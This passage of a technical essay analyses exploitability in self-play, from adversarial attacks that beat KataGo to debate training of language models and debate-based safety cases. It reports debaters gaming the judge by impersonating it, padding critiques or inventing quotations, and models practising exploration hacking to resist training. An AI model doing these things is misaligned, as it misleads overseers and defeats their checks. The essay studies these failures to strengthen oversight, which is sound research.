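Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing prematurely, and trained a second attacker that lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo with the rule and without search. KataGo normally searches through possible continuations, in steps called visits, and 4,096 visits per move make it much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and without the extra rule, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good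 consumer hardware. If both sides play black equally often, the value of the game is a win probability of 0.5, so a 97.3% win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.473 out of a maximum of 0.5.

Training the second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is 14% of KataGo's training compute, while a later estimate is 10%. A human expert learned the attack from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. KataGo typically predicts that it will win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the group.

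### Defences that new attackers broke

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended network using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and attackers beat all three. One of the others was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses.

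| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's compute, relative to the defended network's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 9% | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
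| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The compute figures include the training of the networks that the attackers started from. The transformer's figure is 467% because it was trained for only 563 GPU-days, while its attacker started from the network trained for 2,223 GPU-days and needed about 400 more.

The defences helped somewhat, especially with a lot of search. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring-shaped group, which human players can easily learn to handle. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much compute as the defensive training.

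Several of their failed attacks were also misleading. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the networks they trained on, which might have suggested that those networks were robust, but the round-nine attacker, which trained for longer, could beat all of those networks. Similarly, an attacker trained for 1,401 GPU-days levelled off at a 4% win rate against the final network at 4,096 visits, but the round-nine attacker, trained for 7,337 GPU-days, won 59% of its games against the same network.

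### Ratings and earlier opponents

After nine rounds, the final network beat all the attackers from the first eight, usually losing only a few percent of games, but new attackers won up to 91% of games against it. Beating every earlier opponent or checkpoint therefore doesn't set an upper limit on exploitability, and neither do results inside AlphaStar's league.

A high rating has the same weakness because it summarizes results only against the opponents the network has played. Ratings also reduce playing strength to a single scale. The attackers that beat KataGo lose to human amateurs, so any ordinary rating would imply that they lose practically every game to KataGo.

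Rating and exploitability can even move in opposite directions. The undefended KataGo network won 66% of its games against the nine-round network at 4,096 visits each, although the nine-round network was harder to attack at that level of search. In the 2016 poker competition, Slumbot beat Act1, but local best response won less from Act1. (Both poker figures are lower bounds, so Act1 may not really be the less exploitable of the two.)

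*PokaiTrainer* reports a similar recent case, in which a version with a different search method was competitive against fixed opponents. An attacker based on local best response still exploited it, both when it played its most probable action and when it sampled from its own probabilities. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact best responses because tests against fixed opponents can reward agents that merely exploit those opponents' quirks. Exact best responses are feasible only in small games, and in large ones head-to-head play is still the standard measure, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* notes.

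### Would an average have done better?

The Go attacks targeted single networks from ordinary self-play, so they are strong evidence against trusting the final network just because it plays well. They were not run against a checkpoint mixture, an average-policy network or a network trained with a method such as R-NaD. Both Go papers suggest trying population methods and regularisation towards a reference policy, since these methods might discover such attacks on their own.

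Attacks on KataGo provide some indirect evidence about mixtures. An attack's win rate against a mixture is the weighted average of its win rates against the individual checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on the latest KataGo network also worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. If the networks in between share the weakness, a mixture with linear weights would lose too, because checkpoints from the last three quarters of training make up about 94% of it.

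This is consistent with the regret theorem. Self-play wins half its games on average, so if one fixed strategy would have won 97% of games against the whole sequence of checkpoints, the regret was at least 0.47 and the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful. Averaging removes weaknesses that come and go as training cycles, but it can't remove one that all the checkpoints share because no training opponent ever exploited it.

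But Wang and colleagues also found that attacks on the early checkpoint transferred poorly to later ones, and concluded that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses. An attacker facing a mixture can't rely on a weakness that only one checkpoint has. Finding out which effect is larger would require attacking the last network and the mixture with the same method and budget.

### A test for a debater

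The same procedure would work for a debate-trained language model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes an example in which a generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges. One network plays both generator and critic, and games in both roles update the same weights.

To run the test, the developer would freeze a copy of the debater with the prompt, temperature and reasoning length it will have in deployment, then train a separate network against only that copy. Continuing normal self-play wouldn't work, because the target would change along with the attacker. The attacker's reward should be the judge's verdict alone, with no penalty for diverging from the starting model, because that penalty can keep trick arguments from showing up.

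The test has to use the same judge as training, with the same instructions and the same way of combining votes (Kenton and colleagues average eight), because the judge decides the payoffs and a different judge makes a different game. Length rules also matter. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic won on almost all prompts by writing more and more, because the judge favoured long texts. Their limit is a penalty that grows with the excess, and an attacker might accept the penalty to win more debates. Cutting off statements at the limit would avoid this.

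The attacker also has to play both roles. Suppose it wins 70% of debates as the critic. This may only mean that the game favours critics. Let $a_C$ be its win rate as critic against the frozen generator, and $a_G$ its win rate as generator against the frozen critic. In units of win probability, the unknown value of the game cancels from the sum:

$$e_1+e_2\ \ge\ a_C+a_G-1.$$

With $a_C=0.70$ and $a_G=0.30$, the bound is 0, so the test has found no exploitability. With $a_G=0.55$ instead, the summed exploitability is at least 0.25, or 0.125 if halved. In debates where each side defends one of two given answers, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) swaps the answers between the sides and averages the win rates, because some answers are easier to defend. If the attacker's average is above 0.5, the network is likewise exploitable. With 2,000 fresh debates in each role,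 on questions the attacker hasn't seen, $a_C+a_G$ has a standard error of about 0.016.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's compute budget. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games without using more compute per move than the defender. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on this amount. For a debater, a developer could plot the attacker's win rate in each role after its training has used 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30% of the debater's training compute. This roughly covers the range of the successful attacks on KataGo.

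The attacker's starting point also matters. A copy of the debater is competent from the beginning but probably has the same blind spots. Wang and colleagues started from random weights partly to encourage exploration, and Tseng and colleagues sometimes started from an early attacker to get more varied attacks. Random weights would not work for language, but the attacker could start from an early checkpoint or a different model. It could also search by drafting several statements, sampling the frozen debater's replies and the judge's verdicts, and sending the draft that does best on average.

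A flat curve is hard to interpret because the attacker may be too weak. A developer can check this by planting a weakness in a copy of the debater and measuring how much compute the attacker needs to find it. For example, the copy could be trained to concede whenever its opponent uses a certain kind of argument. If the attacker never finds the planted weakness, a flat curve for the original is little evidence that the debater is hard to exploit. A developer who has kept the checkpoints can also run the same attack on a mixture of them and on a distilled student, and compare those curves with the last network's.

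## What debate training experiments have produced and measured

Debate experiments keep the last network or a checkpoint from late in training. No published experiment appears to have tested a checkpoint mixture or an average-policy network for debate, or to have trained an attacker against a frozen debater to measure exploitability. Researchers have mainly measured answer accuracy, judge accuracy, and how well checkpoints do against each other.

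### One network on both sides

The most detailed evidence comes from debate experiments that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both the generator, which solves competition-style mathematics problems, and the critic, which may write at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen during training. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

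These two rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives, so the usual definitions of equilibrium and exploitability apply. The full game isn't exactly zero-sum, because penalties for overlong critiques and badly formatted answers fall on only one player.

For each problem, the training program picks one turn of the debate at random. The current network plays the earlier turns once, then writes several alternatives for the chosen turn. The judge's verdicts on these alternatives determine how the weights change. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch trains the generator and the rest trains the critic. The current network supplies both sides of every debate, so old checkpoints never play, and there is no averaging step. At deployment, Kenton and colleagues keep only the generator's first response.

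They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual value to keep two-player training stable. A lower learning rate alone wouldn't stop the policies from cycling. Because the reinforcement-learning algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't check whether it also pulls the policy towards a reference policy.

### Accuracy, and who picks the checkpoint

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two simpler kinds of training. In one, the judge rewards the solution without hearing a critic. In the other, a program checks the final answer against the known correct one, which should give roughly the best result possible with any judge.

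| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers. The paper gives a probability of 0.9987 that debate's peak is really higher, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also used different word limits or prompts, so they are not exact repeats of one experiment.

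The more important difference came after the peak. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With debate, this correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

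Kenton and colleagues consider this the more useful result, because developers need debate for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. On such tasks, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and a rising reward may only mean that the model is getting better at fooling the judge. Training therefore has to converge to a good policy and stay there. The peak accuracies in the table don't measure this directly, since finding each run's peak required the correct answers.

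A checkpoint mixture would also spare the developer from choosing a checkpoint, but it could lower accuracy somewhat. The generator answers in its first turn, so the mixture's accuracy is the weighted mean of the checkpoints' accuracies. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 65% to 74.7% over the first 40% of training and then stays there, which is roughly what happened with debate. A mixture with equal weights would have an accuracy of 72.8%, barely above the peak for the judge alone. Weights that increase linearly over training would give 74.2%. With the judge alone, those weights would favour the late checkpoints, which had learned to fool the judge.

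### Had play settled?

A steady win rate in self-play doesn't show that training has settled, because both sides may be changing at the same pace. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, two copies of the current policy tie every game while the policy keeps cycling through the three moves. Kenton and colleagues therefore took checkpoints from a run with a 100-word limit and had each checkpoint's generator debate the critics from the same checkpoint and from the checkpoints 5% of training earlier and later.

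Later generators did better than earlier ones against the same critic for about the first 40% of training, and later critics did better than earlier ones against the same generator for roughly the first 25%. Neither side improved consistently after those points. This fits the accuracy curve, which levelled off around the 40% mark in training. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

This is evidence against a strong cycle. In rock-paper-scissors each policy beats its predecessor, so comparing neighbouring policies would show constant progress throughout the cycle. Noise could still hide a weak cycle, and a cycle that repeats exactly every 5% of training would not show up at all.

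The starting prompt also seems to have little effect on generators' peak accuracy or critics' final behavior. Generators that started with an instruction to give wrong answers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Critics behaved the same way by the end of training whether their prompt asked them to be honest or to make the strongest case against the solution. However, two policies with the same accuracy can still differ in how easily an opponent can exploit them.

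The comparison between neighbours gives only a weak lower bound on exploitability. Let $w(i,j)$ be the win rate of the generator from checkpoint $i$ against the critic from checkpoint $j$. For the network at checkpoint $n$,

$$e_1+e_2\ \ge\ \max_i w(i,n)-\min_j w(n,j),$$

where $i$ and $j$ can be $n$ or either of its neighbours. For example, if the best of the three generators wins 62% of debates against critic $n$, and the best of the three critics holds generator $n$ to 59%, the summed exploitability is at least 0.03. Once neighbouring checkpoints stop improving on each other, this bound is close to 0.

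But a bound near 0 is weak evidence that the network is hard to exploit, because neighbouring checkpoints are almost copies of it. They probably share most of its weaknesses, and nobody trained them to beat a frozen version of it. Neighbouring checkpoints of KataGo would presumably also have looked evenly matched, although an attacker trained specifically to beat KataGo won 97% of their games.

Playing every generator checkpoint against every critic checkpoint would be an easy improvement. With checkpoints every 5%, including the start and the end, there are 441 pairings, and comparing neighbours covers only 61 of them. The others would show, for instance, whether a late generator still does well against the earliest critics. Irving and his co-authors warned about this kind of forgetting when they proposed debate. Playing all the pairings would still miss any attack that no checkpoint had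 learned.

### Critics that mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the generator's accuracy collapsed in the preliminary runs without word limits. In those runs, the critic exploited the judge's bias toward long texts and won almost every debate. When the critic wins whatever the generator writes, good and bad solutions earn the same reward, which gives the generator little training signal.

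Measuring the generator's exploitability would not detect this failure. If the best critic always wins, the value of the game to the generator is 0, so even a generator that writes nonsense has an exploitability of 0.

Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, but critics still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that small flaws were catastrophic. A short limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

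The judge's ability matters too. Another experiment turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Giving the generator a turn to reply helped, and final accuracy came close to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

In preliminary runs, results with a frozen critic were no better than with the judge alone, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning alongside the generator. This makes convergence harder to establish, because neither player is training against a fixed opponent.

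Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less encouraging result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the generator's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training continued. In a version where the critic spoke last, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

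One likely reason for the difference is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their starting model could already solve. They also limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues believe was meant to leave room for improvement. Wells and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the solutions and of the judge's verdicts, but didn't report exploitability or test an average of checkpoints. Their results show that accuracy can keep rising while the judge gets worse, so accuracy alone doesn't reliably show that the game is going well.

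In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first end-to-end test of a variant called prover–estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes judge exploitation as an open challenge for debate training.

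### Earlier debate training

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories. The debaters can read the story, while the judge sees only the passages they quote. Each debater has to defend an assigned answer, unlike Kenton and colleagues' generator, which can choose what to argue for. The judge is a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human judgments.

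Arnesen and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. Each pair here is two speeches for the same side of the same debate, and the better speech is the one that leaves the judge more confident in that side. The current model produced 7,512 pairs through self-play in each of two iterations. For the second iteration, they pooled all the pairs and trained again from the original supervised model. All their results are for checkpoints from this last round.

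The network trained on the pooled data learns which speeches did better against two earlier opponents, so it is closer to a best response to a mixture of those opponents than to an average-policy network, which learns to copy what earlier policies did. Fictitious play also trains such responses, but its guarantee covers their average, not the latest one.

Arnesen and colleagues measured skill with a tournament between checkpoints in which the debaters swapped sides on every question. The supervised model had an estimated win rate of 31% against an average debater, and the fully trained model had 67%. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between copies of the fully trained model.

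In direct matches, the fully trained model beat the supervised model 82.5% of the time. Because the models swap sides, the value of the game is a win probability of 0.5, so the supervised model has an exploitability of at least 0.325. The tournament gives no useful bound for the fully trained model, because nobody trained an opponent to beat it. Arnesen and colleagues did not test a checkpoint mixture or an average policy.

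Cycling may have mattered little in this experiment. The judge was just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutations affected its decisions. If a speech's persuasiveness did not depend on what the opponent said, cycles would be impossible. Debaters would only need to find the most persuasive speeches, and the last network could be close to equilibrium without averaging. This would no longer hold if refutations began to affect the judge's decisions, as debate's designers hope they will.

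*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied regret theory to debate before either of these experiments. It studies follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each statement's score against everything the opponent has said so far, then picks the statement with the highest total. With $N$ possible statements, its total regret after $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For statements of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and ignoring constant factors, an average regret of 0.1 would take about 108,000 rounds. The theory also assumes that the algorithm has a procedure for finding the best of about $10^{470}$ statements.

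Chen and colleagues' experiment tests only whether noise helps. GPT-3.5 debaters argued over 100 reading-comprehension questions, with random errors added to the scores they saw and some randomness in their word choice. The judge picked the correct answer more often than when the debaters were deterministic (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). The debaters didn't train, so there was no sequence of policies to average and the regret theorem doesn't apply to the result.

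### Populations and self-play in other language games

The closest thing to a population of debaters is a set of prompts rather than networks. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* has one unchanged language model debate itself using 35 prompts from seven families, such as rationality and emotional appeal. After each tournament, the program discards the lower-rated half of each family and has a language model write variants of the rest, except that one family keeps its worst prompts as a check. After 20 generations, the 15 highest-rated prompts enter the final evaluation.

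PSRO would have kept the losing prompts and computed an equilibrium mixture, because a prompt that loses to most others may still beat the current leader. In one run, the rationality prompts led for most generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. A developer who picked the top-rated prompt could therefore have got a very different debater by stopping slightly earlier.

In other language games, one current model also usually plays both sides. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has a model write difficult tasks for itself and then solve them. In the zero-sum version, a penalty for diverging from the starting model keeps the model from writing meaningless tasks. The same penalty could damp cycles, but the evaluation uses AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark that can't test this. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning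 for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model both to write requests that provoke harmful replies and to answer them safely.

*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trains a language model to play a hider-seeker game. In its iterative version, the opponent in each stage is a frozen copy of the model from the previous stage, the same setup that produces the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Before training, the model's seeker beat its own hider by an average of 6.8 points per 50-round match. After three stages, the margin was 17 points. The seeker could have improved, the hider could have got worse, or both. The study also tests the model against fixed opponents, and in a separate self-play run the results rose and fell across six checkpoints.

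*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) does use an average, in the form of a written summary of the opponent's past policies. A language model reads the summary and writes a new policy to beat it, which another prompt then gives to the model that plays the game. Unlike drawing one past policy per game, summarizing them can easily blend several plans into one that none of the past policies would have followed, so the regret theorem doesn't apply to the summary.

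Exploitability has been tested in simpler games. In the Liar's Poker tests in *Beyond Reasoning*, the attackers' winnings fell by about three-quarters over the program's training, to about 0.25 per round. The debate studies don't include a comparable measurement of exploitability over training.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures the exploitability of ordinary language models with no debate training in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. For each prompt, half of a model's replies are used to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how much that action earns, so that lucky guesses don't count as exploitability.

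Without a random number generator, the six models let the opponent earn between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. With one, the opponent gained at most 14%, and its gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna was statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The analysis was designed after the replies had come in.) A language model can therefore be quite predictable even in a game where it only has to mix two actions. Measuring this was easy because the opponent also had only two actions, whereas finding the best reply to a debater would require training an attacker.

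## From low exploitability to honest answers

A developer who trains a model by debate wants correct answers, but low exploitability only means that the model is hard to beat. Concluding that its answers are also correct requires further assumptions about the training, the judge and the questions.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, write out such an argument step by step. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe where it will be used. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims:

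- Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate doesn't grow during deployment.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

They define honesty as giving correct answers, regardless of what the model believes. They also say nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

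### What training has to achieve

At an approximate global equilibrium, the debaters' summed exploitability is low. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to show first that training has reached a *local* equilibrium, where small changes to its policy no longer help either debater. Diminishing returns from further training would be evidence of this. Showing that the local equilibrium is also a global one is much harder, because a better policy may be very different from anything the debaters have tried.

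Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it could find. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to underperform selectively, and these models resisted later reinforcement learning.

The safety case therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing high rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get such guarantees and call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater, train the other further, and see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. This is the same test as training an attacker, but an attacker copied from the debater might avoid the same arguments the debater does.

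Averaging can't close this gap. Suppose a wrong answer wins 60% of debates against every critic that training produced, while the correct answer wins 55%. Suppose also that a counterargument no critic tried would defeat the wrong answer every time. The late checkpoints all give the wrong answer, and their average almost always does too. The regret theorem still holds, because the critic has a regret of about 0.6 per debate, since it would have won every time with the missing counterargument. But the training records don't include that argument, so a developer who estimates regret from them would get an estimate close to zero.

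### From exploitability to a share of wrong answers

Suppose training did succeed, and the debater that gives the answer has a policy $x$ with exploitability $\varepsilon$. Let $v$ be the value of the game to this debater and $y^*$ an equilibrium policy for its opponent. Against $y^*$, no policy earns more than $v$, so honest answers earn at most $v$. Now assume that dishonest answers earn at least $g$ less, that is, at most $v-g$. If the debater answers dishonestly with probability $p$, then

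$$v-\varepsilon=\min_y u(x,y)\le u(x,y^*)\le(1-p)\,v+p\,(v-g)=v-pg,$$

and therefore

$$p\le\frac{\varepsilon}{g}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $g=0.2$, at most 10% of answers are dishonest. If distilling the mixture into one network adds 0.05 to exploitability, the limit rises to 35%.

The $\varepsilon$ here is the answering debater's own exploitability. A figure summed over both players is safe to use because it is never smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a paper reports half that sum, the figure has to be doubled first, so a reported 0.02 would allow 20% dishonest answers. The exploitability found by a trained attacker can't be used in the formula, because it is only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

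For a checkpoint mixture, $p$ is the weighted mean of the checkpoints' error rates. A 10% limit on $p$ allows one checkpoint in ten to be wrong every time, and the last network could be one of these.

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they hoped that debaters close to equilibrium would sometimes miss arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, and they called this far from a solid argument. The formula replaces this hope with a number, but only if someone can show that $g$ is well above zero.

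*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this type for one set of rules. A prover answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim to break down further, and after $d$ rounds a human judges one small claim directly. In each round, the prover earns a reward for correctly saying whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low.

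These rules address obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate with the computing power it has. In ordinary debate, a critic who can't point to the flaw loses. Under these rules, the estimator can give every subclaim a somewhat lower probability, and the prover gains little because it can't tell which probabilities are wrong.

In the proof, the stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ in each round, so that an honest prover can win back at the end whatever a dishonest estimator took from it earlier. Here $\rho$ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The reward for the answer itself is therefore the smallest, and the honest prover's guaranteed payoff, which corresponds to $g$, is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of rounds of subclaims. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of the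 studies of a drug find that it works, the claim is about what most of them find, and $\rho=4$. With two rounds of subclaims, $g$ is 1/64.

Their theorem then guarantees that wrong answers stay below 10% if the prover's payoff is within about 0.0003 of the best possible, on a scale from −1 to 1. With five rounds, the tolerance is about 0.000005. On the same scale, half the exploitability of the MMD networks that Rudolph and colleagues checked was still 0.14 and 0.20 in small board games.

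The theorem also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim in some suitable argument, and that this argument isn't too sensitive to small errors. In the two-round example, both conditions have to hold for all but about 0.03% of questions. If only the sensitivity condition fails, the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may lose too. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined this condition.)

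Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This test works only against a strong estimator. The theorem guarantees that *some* estimator holds a dishonest prover to a low payoff, but training may not produce one that good.

### When the judge can be fooled

The formula gives no limit when $g$ is zero, and when $g$ is negative, training closer to equilibrium makes the debater less honest. Suppose that against the best possible critic, a correct answer wins 45% of debates and a popular misconception wins 55%. The value of the game is then 0.55, and the only policy with an exploitability of 0 always gives the misconception.

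*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes assuming that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though we don't know which ones. If $g$ is at least 0.2 on all but a fraction $\beta$ of questions, the limit on the fraction of dishonest answers becomes $\beta+\varepsilon/g$. With $\beta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $g=0.2$, this is 15%. Better training can reduce only the second term.

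However, $\beta$ has to count the questions on which the judge is wrong *after the debate*, which may be many more than the simple claims the judge gets wrong. If a judge misjudges 1% of simple claims and an argument could lead to any of 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one is misjudged (if the errors are independent). A debater that knows the judge well can try to steer the debate to a misjudged claim. Voudouris makes this objection to debate in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* and suggests using juries. Juries help if the jurors make different mistakes, but can make things worse if the jurors share a bias.

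No one has directly measured $g$ for a trained debater near equilibrium, but experiments with untrained debaters give a rough idea. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. If two honest debaters each win half the time, and a dishonest one wins as often as the judge is wrong, then $g$ is the judge's accuracy after the debate minus 0.5.

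| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Implied $g$ | Limit on dishonest answers at $\varepsilon=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.08 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.40 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.29 | 7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −0.03 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% | −0.30 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% | −0.42 | none |

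Debate clearly helped the human judges, about half of whom the researchers had selected because they held a false belief about the topic. A single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help them. But the humans were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate, and $g$ depends on the judge's final accuracy, not on how much debate improved it. Claude Sonnet 4 has a much larger $g$ than the humans because it already knew most of the answers, even though debate seems to have made it less accurate (p = 0.068). Its larger $g$ is therefore little reassurance to a developer who needs debate for questions the judge can't answer.

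In the last two rows, the judges' instructions contained a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of Gemini's mistakes but made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. All these values of $g$ are averages, so a judge can be nearly always wrong on some questions even when $g$ is positive. Training debaters to win could raise or lower these values.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems, and let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposed solution. If the proposer's payoff is its chance of approval, $g$ is the approval rate for correct solutions minus the rate for wrong ones. In three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, debate cut the approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the proposer argue unopposed. The approval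 rate for correct solutions hardly changed, so $g$ rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10.

In the other two pairings, debate had no measurable effect. The critics were no better than the judges at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues suggest that anyone planning to rely on debate first test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

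Evidence from other settings is mixed too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described to models a judge who disagreed with them, then asked the models to choose a side on moral and other subjective questions. The models tended to choose the judge's side, although they were more persuasive when they argued for their own. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports that, in image tasks with a frozen judge, accuracy fell as a single adviser became more capable but stayed flat with two opposing debaters. Debate was still barely better than combining the judge's verdicts on many random parts of the image.

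Some earlier successes may also owe less to the method than they seemed to. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalyzed previous work on simple oversight methods and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Critics have already learned to exploit the judge in debate training, so a developer can't assume that $g$ will stay positive just because it started positive. The developer has to measure it again with the trained debaters, on questions with known answers.

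### An average over questions

Exploitability is averaged over the training questions. If an honest debater would certainly win on every question, an exploitability of 0.02 can mean a loss of 0.02 on each question or total failure on 2% of them. Likewise, with $g=0.2$, the 10% of answers that are dishonest could come from a 10% error rate on every question or a 100% error rate on one question in ten.

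The guarantees for prover-estimator debate are averages of the same kind, so they become weaker if users ask different questions from those in training. Suppose 1% of training questions are about drug interactions, and a debater gets every one of them wrong and loses 0.2 on each. These errors add only 0.002 to its exploitability. But if a hospital then uses the model mainly for drug interactions, most of its answers will be wrong.

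Buhl and colleagues deal with this by restricting where the agent works. It runs in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues assume every error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotaging the research would still take many bad actions.

This depends on errors being spread out. Suppose a session has 200 actions, sabotage takes at least 40 bad ones, and the error rate is 10%. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage is below 1 in 10,000. But suppose the agent is a checkpoint mixture with a tenth of its weight on checkpoints that always act badly, and the program draws one checkpoint for the whole session. The error rate is still 10%, but the chance of sabotage is now also 10%. The equilibrium guarantee requires keeping one checkpoint for a whole game, which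 becomes a risk if the whole session counts as one game.

In the safety case, a separately trained checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition helps against random mistakes, but a paper that exploits a bias in the judge may still pass every time.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails where a single error could be disastrous. In that case, limiting the average error rate isn't enough, and a developer also needs some reason to believe that the remaining errors won't be harmful.

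### Does a debater have to randomize?

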